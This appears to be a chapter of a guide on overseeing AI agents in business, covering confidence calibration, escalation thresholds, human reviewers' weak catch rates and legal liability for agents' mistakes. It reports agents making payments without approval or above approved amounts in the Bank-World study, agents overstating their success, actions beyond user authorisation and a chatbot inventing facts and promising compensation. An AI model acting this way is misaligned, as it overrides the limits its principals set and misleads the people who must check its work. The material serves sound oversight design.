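The wholesaler can estimate the agent's average error rate by checking a sample of invoices, but the rate can vary widely between types of invoice. The agent may get 1 in 1,000 wrong for a supplier it has dealt with for years and 1 in 10 wrong for a first invoice in a foreign currency. The cost rule therefore works best with a separate probability of error for each decision. The obvious way to get one is to ask the agent how confident it is.

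That is safe only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the decisions to which it gives 90% confidence, for example, should be correct. The agent also has to give lower confidence to the decisions that turn out wrong. An agent that reports 99% for every invoice and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its confidence to choose which invoices to open. If an agent ranks its decisions well but states confidence that is much too high, the firm can replace each figure with the success rate it has observed for similar figures in the past.

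Most tests have found that models are overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2025 and earlier to answer questions and state their confidence. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task that involved guessing people's age at death, they gave their guesses a 34.2% chance of being close enough, but only 9.6% were. If an agent like this escalated invoices when its confidence was low, it would escalate too many routine ones and too few difficult ones.

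Agents that carry out long tasks have done worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and the same models then estimated whether each solution worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

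The estimates were also barely better than guessing at separating working solutions from failed ones. Telling the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For the GPT model, this lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it gave no new information about which ones worked, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked much better. The other two models seemed to get better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

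*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated at each step of a task but not for the task as a whole, because errors at different steps are related. In experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident.

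In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), each newer Claude model was less overconfident than the last, and several models learned from experience to lower their estimates, though none fully corrected them. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' scores were useful for ranking cases but needed correction before use as probabilities. All these tests used models that are now several versions old, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may have changed. A firm can measure it by comparing its own agent's stated confidence with the results of expert review.

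Even a small gap between the agent's reported confidence and its actual accuracy costs money. Suppose the agent is 99% likely to be right about a €3,000 payment but reports 99.5%. Assume also that a review costs €8 and catches every error, and that 40% of a wrong payment can't be recovered. At 99.5%, only payments above €4,000 go to review, so this one goes through unchecked. The wholesaler saves €8 but takes on an expected loss of €12. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, expected cost rises as the agent's estimates get further from the truth in either direction.

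Large payments require extremely high confidence, which is hard to check. For a €20,000 payment with 40% unrecoverable, the threshold is 1 − 8 ÷ 8,000 = 99.9%. To confirm that decisions marked "99.9%" are that reliable, the wholesaler would need about 3,000 of them without an error. It will rarely have that many large payments, so stated confidence is least useful for the largest ones.

It also fails on unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten new stations, its risk estimates could be much too low. They added a rule that treats any case unlike the training data as having at least a 50% chance of error, and the rule sent every case at the new stations to review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but that result assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time. The wholesaler could likewise send cases involving new suppliers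 or currencies to review, as long as there aren't too many.

A more complex risk score may not help either. At the original station, Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of warning signal into a score that ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone. But the resulting policy cost the equivalent of 0.567 of a review per day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence.

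### How readily do agents escalate when left to decide?

A firm could simply tell its agent to ask when unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what happens then, using eight models from four families and records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had marked a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer had preferred. (A fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check, and the models escalated most of those cases.)

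In each trial, the model first saw a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made a prediction and gave a reason. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

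The cost rule can also be used to calculate how much a mistake would have to cost, relative to a review, to justify a given threshold. If a model acts at 81% confidence or higher, that threshold implies that a mistake costs about 5 times as much as a review, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
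| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model tended to escalate even when the hint suggested near certainty. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the basic version of the test, nobody told the models what a mistake would cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But for the wholesaler's €2,000 payment, where a mistake costs as much as 100 reviews, six of the eight models would act much too readily, and the other two would escalate so often that the firm would gain little from using them.

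DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did when told "85%", its estimate of its own accuracy was presumably about 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations (66%) of model and type of case. A firm that tests only a model's average calibration can miss large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

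In the next experiment, two models were told that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so acting was the better choice only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. In some runs, the models could also reason for longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
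| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling the smaller model the costs barely helped unless it could also reason through them. Reasoning without the costs didn't help because the model made better predictions but also escalated less. The effect of writing "escalate if the risk is high" in an agent's instructions will therefore probably depend on the model.

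Finally, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in the training examples.

The trained model had been given its accuracy when it achieved this result. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to apply the cost rule, which a firm can do in one line of ordinary code, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong.

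The experiments also covered only yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs, and all eight models were well behind the best current ones. For loans, an answer counted as right if it matched the lender's decision, whether or not that decision was sensible.

### Starting from a reliability target

A firm may not know what a mistake costs, only that, for example, 95% of its decisions must be right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called READY for this situation. The firm runs the agent on past cases with known answers and finds the cheapest review policy that meets the target. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. The policy passes only if the lower end of the statistical range for its reliability is above the target.

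The policy in their study was a simple confidence threshold. The system accepted the agent's answer if its stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent the case to a person. If the agent keeps a share s of cases and gets a share a of those right, and the reviewer gets a share h of the rest right, then

reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases of clinical audit, checking patients' records against medical standards. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half the cases to choose each review policy and half to test it. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%, so an ordinary ranking would put them level. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

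The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A calculation from the published figures puts Sonnet 5's accuracy at about 84% on the cases it kept, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that a firm can't use accuracy alone to predict how much review an agent will need.

The exact gap is less reliable. A system that reports only a few confidence levels, such as 85%, 90% and 95%, can use only a few thresholds, so it may have to send many more cases to review than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better-ordered confidence, but needed nearly twice as much review because it reported too few levels. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems over a range of targets.

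The results also depend on an assumption about people. No clinician actually reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however hard they were. Since the agents' accepted answers were always less reliable than that, no policy could exceed 90% overall, even one that sent everything to a person. The assumption affects the comparison between systems too:

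| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4: cases reviewed | Sonnet 5: cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Sonnet 5's advantage almost disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 points with weaker ones. A firm would therefore have to measure how good its own reviewers are before using the method.

GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least review of any system, at 10.9%, but it failed the test on unseen cases. Its estimated reliability on those cases was 76.2%, but it failed because the statistical range went down to 72.5%. Across all systems and targets, 95% of policies qualified when Chatrath and colleagues chose them by aiming five points above the target, compared with 46% when they aimed for the target itself.

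A 76% target would be far too low for payments. The target could be set higher, but the basic method also counts every error equally, so a wrong €50 payment matters as much as a wrong €50,000 one. It suits work in which mistakes have similar consequences. For the wholesaler, the money limit is the better starting point.

### Amounts, categories, confidence or later review

Fixed amounts are easy to explain, enforce and audit. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier by itself because its limit is $5,000. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs two approvers, as does anything above $25,000. But a fixed amount ignores everything else about the payment, and it works badly for decisions that don't involve a single amount. When the electronics company put its flagship device on sale at 85% off, the error was small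 on each sale but large in total, so a limit on the percentage price change would have been more useful.

One way to decide which actions need approval is to sort them into categories. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. The paper sorts actions by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money but can misdirect every later payment, so it needs a person's approval. If the categories are too broad, people have to approve harmless actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to maintain a long list.

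Confidence scores can flag a doubtful decision even when it is under the money limit and in a harmless category. Given the evidence on calibration, though, it is safer to use low scores to add reviews than to use high scores to skip them.

Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards avoids holding up the work, but it only works if the money can be recovered. IMDA gives the example of weekly checks backed by a right to reverse purchases, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that online marketplaces could build in a cooling-off period for deals between agents. Suppose a €3,000 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the wholesaler would lose only 5% of the money if it found the mistake within a week. A review that catches every mistake costs €8 if done before payment. Done a week later, it costs €8 plus an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.05 × €3,000 = €1.50. If waiting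 for approval brings a 1 in 20 chance of missing a 2% discount for early payment, the delay costs €3 on average, so the later review is cheaper. A clerk who sees a week's payments together may also notice a pattern, such as one supplier's invoices all being slightly too high.

These methods fit together. Using the figures above and a clerk who catches half of all errors, the wholesaler might adopt the following policy:

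| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Payment up to €4,000 to a known supplier, with order and delivery matching | Agent pays, and the clerk checks a sample each week |
| Payment above €4,000 | Clerk approves first |
| First invoice above €200 under a new contract | Clerk approves first |
| Irreversible payment above €1,600 | Clerk approves first |
| Unusually low confidence, at any amount | Clerk approves first |
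| Monthly total for a supplier above an agreed cap | Agent stops until the clerk has looked |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | A person makes the change |

### Making the threshold hold

An agent might not follow an approval threshold that exists only in its instructions. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models banking tasks in which they had to get approval for a particular payment and amount before making it. In the audited attempts, Gemini acted without approval 12 times, Opus 11 times and Sol 8 times. Gemini also exceeded the approved amount five times. In one case, it had approval for $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that a revised request was still pending. Sol made five payments that were $20.47 too low. The payment system should therefore enforce the threshold itself and refuse any payment that doesn't match an approval exactly.

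It should also check the agent's current limit just before payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a buyer who mistakenly gives a purchasing agent a limit of $20,000 and corrects it to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent has read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above $10,000. A check just before the final commitment would have stopped the purchase. Approval for one large payment should not raise the agent's general limit. In the *Provable Authority* example, approval of the $50,000 payment applies only to that transaction, and the system judges the agent's next proposal against the same $5,000 and $25,000 limits.

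## Do people who approve agents' decisions catch the errors?

Sending a doubtful payment to the clerk protects the wholesaler only if the clerk notices when the payment is wrong. Many firms rely on people for this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the builders of 86 agent systems in live use or on trial, reports that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

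The 74% figure is limited evidence of how closely people supervise agents in use. Only 31 builders answered the question, so it represents about 23 systems. They could choose several methods, and 52% chose AI judges. Their answers cover experts who test an agent during development as well as people who approve its actions in use. A clearer sign of supervision is that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews with 20 teams, Pan and colleagues also found agents that suggested actions for an expert to approve.

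### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

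The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, because most of the requests may be sound. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk approves 970 of 1,000 payments. If the 30 refused payments were the only wrong ones, the clerk made no mistakes. If 60 were wrong and the clerk refused 10 of them along with 20 correct ones, five out of six errors went through. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that newer models were making better requests.

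Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, so counting only their approvals would miss much of their supervision.

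Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing which decisions are wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic then compared the testers' responses with those of its classifier, an AI model that automatically blocks risky commands.

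| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have caught few more than the classifier alone. If the wholesaler's clerk caught 13.6% of errors instead of half, the approval limit calculated earlier would rise from €4,000 to about €14,700.

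The clerk may well do better than the testers, who were working in a practice environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with its classifier. The classifier did worse on harder cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

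### Reviewers with time to look

People who approve commands in the middle of a project may give each one only a few seconds. Two groups of researchers studied people who had several minutes to examine an agent's work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a record of its steps.

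In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 attempts they completed ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two.

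The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

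In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and compared this display with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
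| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers participants caught, but its averages imply that they caught no more with the new display and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants caught errors faster, but with so few people the difference could be chance. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they had accepted, which gave them less reason to look again.

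The other experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

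In one task, which resembled accounts work, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, but the hardest one only 8%. A firm therefore can't assume that a clerk who spots duplicate invoices will also spot a misread contract.

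Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 defects:

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
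| Fixed it | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, participants had done more than the required check, so a log of their activity would have made them look like careful reviewers. But many had asked the agent to check its own work or had run an example that could not expose the problem.

These participants were writing code or answering questions, so their results may not carry over to finance. Checking an invoice against a delivery record is easier than finding an obscure programming fault. But the experiments contained far more errors than a typical batch of invoices, and a clerk who sees one wrong payment in a hundred may be less alert. The closest financial comparison comes from the test by He and colleagues, in which two finance students found roughly half of the planted errors. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the wholesaler's clerk would catch a similar share, but the true figure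 could be much lower or higher. The 90% accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for their reviewers looks optimistic compared with the 73% and 77% in the browser study.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The EU's AI Act, in its rules on human oversight, mentions the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe how this bias can arise in ordinary work. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some trusted the agent more when working with an unfamiliar programming library, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave the same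 task to two agents and felt reassured when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

The interviews can't measure how many errors these habits let through. Some developers reviewed very thoroughly, and one read every line of code. The habits save time and often work. An accounts clerk might develop a similar habit of approving every invoice that has a green "matched" label.

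Anchoring happens when people see the agent's answer before they have formed their own. For example, a clerk who sees a proposed payment of €4,800 may look for that amount on the invoice, find it and approve. If the clerk had started with the delivery record, they would have calculated €4,320. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the main obstacles to good oversight, but the research it cites mostly concerns other kinds of AI and automation.

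Habituation is a gradual loss of attention after many uneventful approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that attention can fade even faster. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

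Even an attentive reviewer may have too much to read. Nine of the 12 people in the first browser study complained about the length or clarity of the agent's record. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Someone approving a payment might likewise have to recheck the whole invoice after an agent corrected the quantity, in case it had also changed the tax.

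Loss of skill takes longer. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that people must handle the difficult cases while losing the practice they need to do so. Developers reported understanding agent-written code less well than their own. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This shows that reviewers need to know the work itself, but not that using agents had made anyone less skilled.

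Reviewers may also not know what the agent has assumed. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affected the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. An invoice agent might assume that a delivery note covers the whole order when a second delivery is still due, and a clerk who checks the arithmetic correctly could still approve the wrong amount.

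### Which remedies work?

The fall in the testers' catch rate suggests that people should review fewer decisions. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the firm also has to choose which decisions to send for review. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an AI judge score each answer, send the low-confidence ones to experts and spot-check a random sample of the rest.

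Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and an automatic check sends the clerk 50 payments that include 8 of the errors. About one in six of the payments the clerk sees is now wrong, instead of one in a hundred, so the clerk has more reason to look closely. Two errors remain among the other 950 payments, so the wholesaler still needs to check some of those at random.

The clerk could work out the amount from the order and delivery record before the software shows the agent's figure, to guard against anchoring on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier experiments with AI decision aids in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, although people may like such systems less. None of the agent studies described here tested this on payments. It takes almost as long as doing the work by hand, so it makes most sense for large or unusual payments. If the two figures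 differ, someone should recheck the records.

**Visible assumptions.** Participants in the browser studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, but in the third study they caught the same number of errors with or without them. One reason may be that the checklist showed a green tick for every requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks made participants too confident. A payment screen could instead take its information from the warehouse and show "billed: 100, delivered: 90". That should work better because it gives the clerk independent evidence, but the browser studies did not test it.

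The most direct way for a firm to measure its own catch rate is to add payments it knows are wrong to the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk catches. The payment system must block all of these payments, whatever the clerk decides. A precise figure requires many planted errors. If the clerk catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

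Planted errors may also improve reviewing if people learn what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants recognised the defects more often but did not make additional checks more often. Every participant received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

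The firm should vary the errors it plants, since a clerk who learns that the planted errors are always duplicate invoices will look for duplicates and may neglect other errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

**Authority and time to refuse.** *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a real control only if they see the right evidence before the agent acts, have an independent basis for judgment, and can stop the action. The argument is conceptual, and there is little direct evidence for it. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time went on fixing it.

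Reviewers may need more choices than "approve" and "refuse". Four participants in the first browser study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission. The wholesaler's clerk, for example, should be able to change the payment to €4,320 or hold it while the warehouse recounts the boxes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward volume. A clerk with a target of 200 invoices a day has a good reason not to spend 20 minutes querying one of them. The wholesaler could test this advice by removing the target for a few months and seeing whether the clerk catches more of the planted errors.

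## Is a business bound by a mistaken deal, promise or payment its agent made?

Some wrong orders, refunds and payments will get past both the automatic checks and the clerk. The business usually has to honour them, because courts tend to treat its software's actions as its own. Many of the exceptions depend on what the other side knew about the mistake.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

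In law, an agent is a person, such as a company's buyer, who has agreed to act for someone else (the principal) and can commit the principal to contracts. If a buyer with a €5,000 limit signs an order for €50,000, the company may be able to refuse it, unless it gave the supplier reason to think the buyer had the authority. If the company isn't bound, the supplier may have a claim against the buyer personally.

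Software can't agree to act for anyone, and nobody can sue it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential but non-binding summary of US law, therefore classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that this makes it hard for a business to argue that its agent acted on its own.

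A spending limit in the agent's settings therefore gives the wholesaler little protection against a supplier who does not know about it. The wholesaler would have a better argument if it had told its suppliers in writing that it would not honour agent orders above €5,000.

A US appeals court also treated an AI agent as a tool in August 2026, although the case was not about a contract. Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access because Perplexity's shopping agent worked inside customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers.

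The ruling is narrow. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because everything went through the customer's browser. The court did not decide who must pay when such an agent buys the wrong thing, and it left room for Amazon to bring contract claims.

### Contracts that nobody read

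In the US, the main law on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The version in West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* also covers a contract between a person and a program.

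UETA's comments explain that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. In one example, which closely resembles the wholesaler's agent, a computer that monitors stock sends a purchase order in its owner's name, and the order counts as the owner's act.

The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within preset instructions. They also foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software was developed. But Section 14 does not require preset instructions, so it probably covers an AI agent that chooses the quantity for itself.

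UETA leaves most questions about a contract's terms and validity to ordinary contract law, but section 10 has some rules on errors in electronic messages:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, only one of them followed it, and the other would have found the error by following it too | The party that followed it can cancel |
| A person makes a slip when dealing with someone else's program, which gave no chance to prevent or correct it | The person can cancel after giving prompt notice and taking reasonable steps to return what they received, if they have not benefited from it |
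| Any other error | The contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply |

The rule on slips covers only those a person makes when dealing with another party's software. Suppose a café owner types 100 instead of 10 into a wholesaler's sales agent, which accepts the order without asking for confirmation. The owner can cancel, and the wholesaler can't remove that right by contract. But the wholesaler can't use the rule if its own purchasing agent orders 1,000 instead of 100, and a shopper can't use it if their AI assistant orders the wrong size, because in neither case did a person make the slip.

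An agreed procedure could help the wholesaler more. UETA's definition of a security procedure includes callbacks, so the supplier could agree to phone the wholesaler about any order more than twice the usual size. If the supplier skipped the call and shipped 1,000 units, the wholesaler could cancel, provided that the call would have revealed the error. The wholesaler probably couldn't cancel an order for 100 units just because it already had 400 in stock, since the agent sent the order it meant to send and the mistake was in deciding to buy.

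### When an agent misinforms a customer

An agent can also cost a business money by telling a customer something untrue. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a return for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle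 the claim.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

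The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page, but Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so that defence failed too.

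Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages calculation contains two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88 on the decision's own figures.

The ruling has limited legal weight. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked.

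Rivers held Air Canada liable for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a contract. A company that had tested its agent on thousands of refund questions and quickly corrected any errors could therefore argue in its defence that it had taken reasonable care, even if a customer still received a wrong answer.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A man surnamed Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang challenged it, the system promised compensation if it was wrong (¥100,000, according to Gowling WLG) and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly ¥10,000 and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system can't make binding statements of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised this one to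 make them on its behalf. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

Both rulings rejected the idea that the software was a legal person, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions, including questions about fares. But Liang was using an AI system to look up a university, and the system's developer had never given it the job of offering compensation. A retailer that sets up an agent to grant refunds would therefore find it hard to rely on the Hangzhou ruling.

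The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

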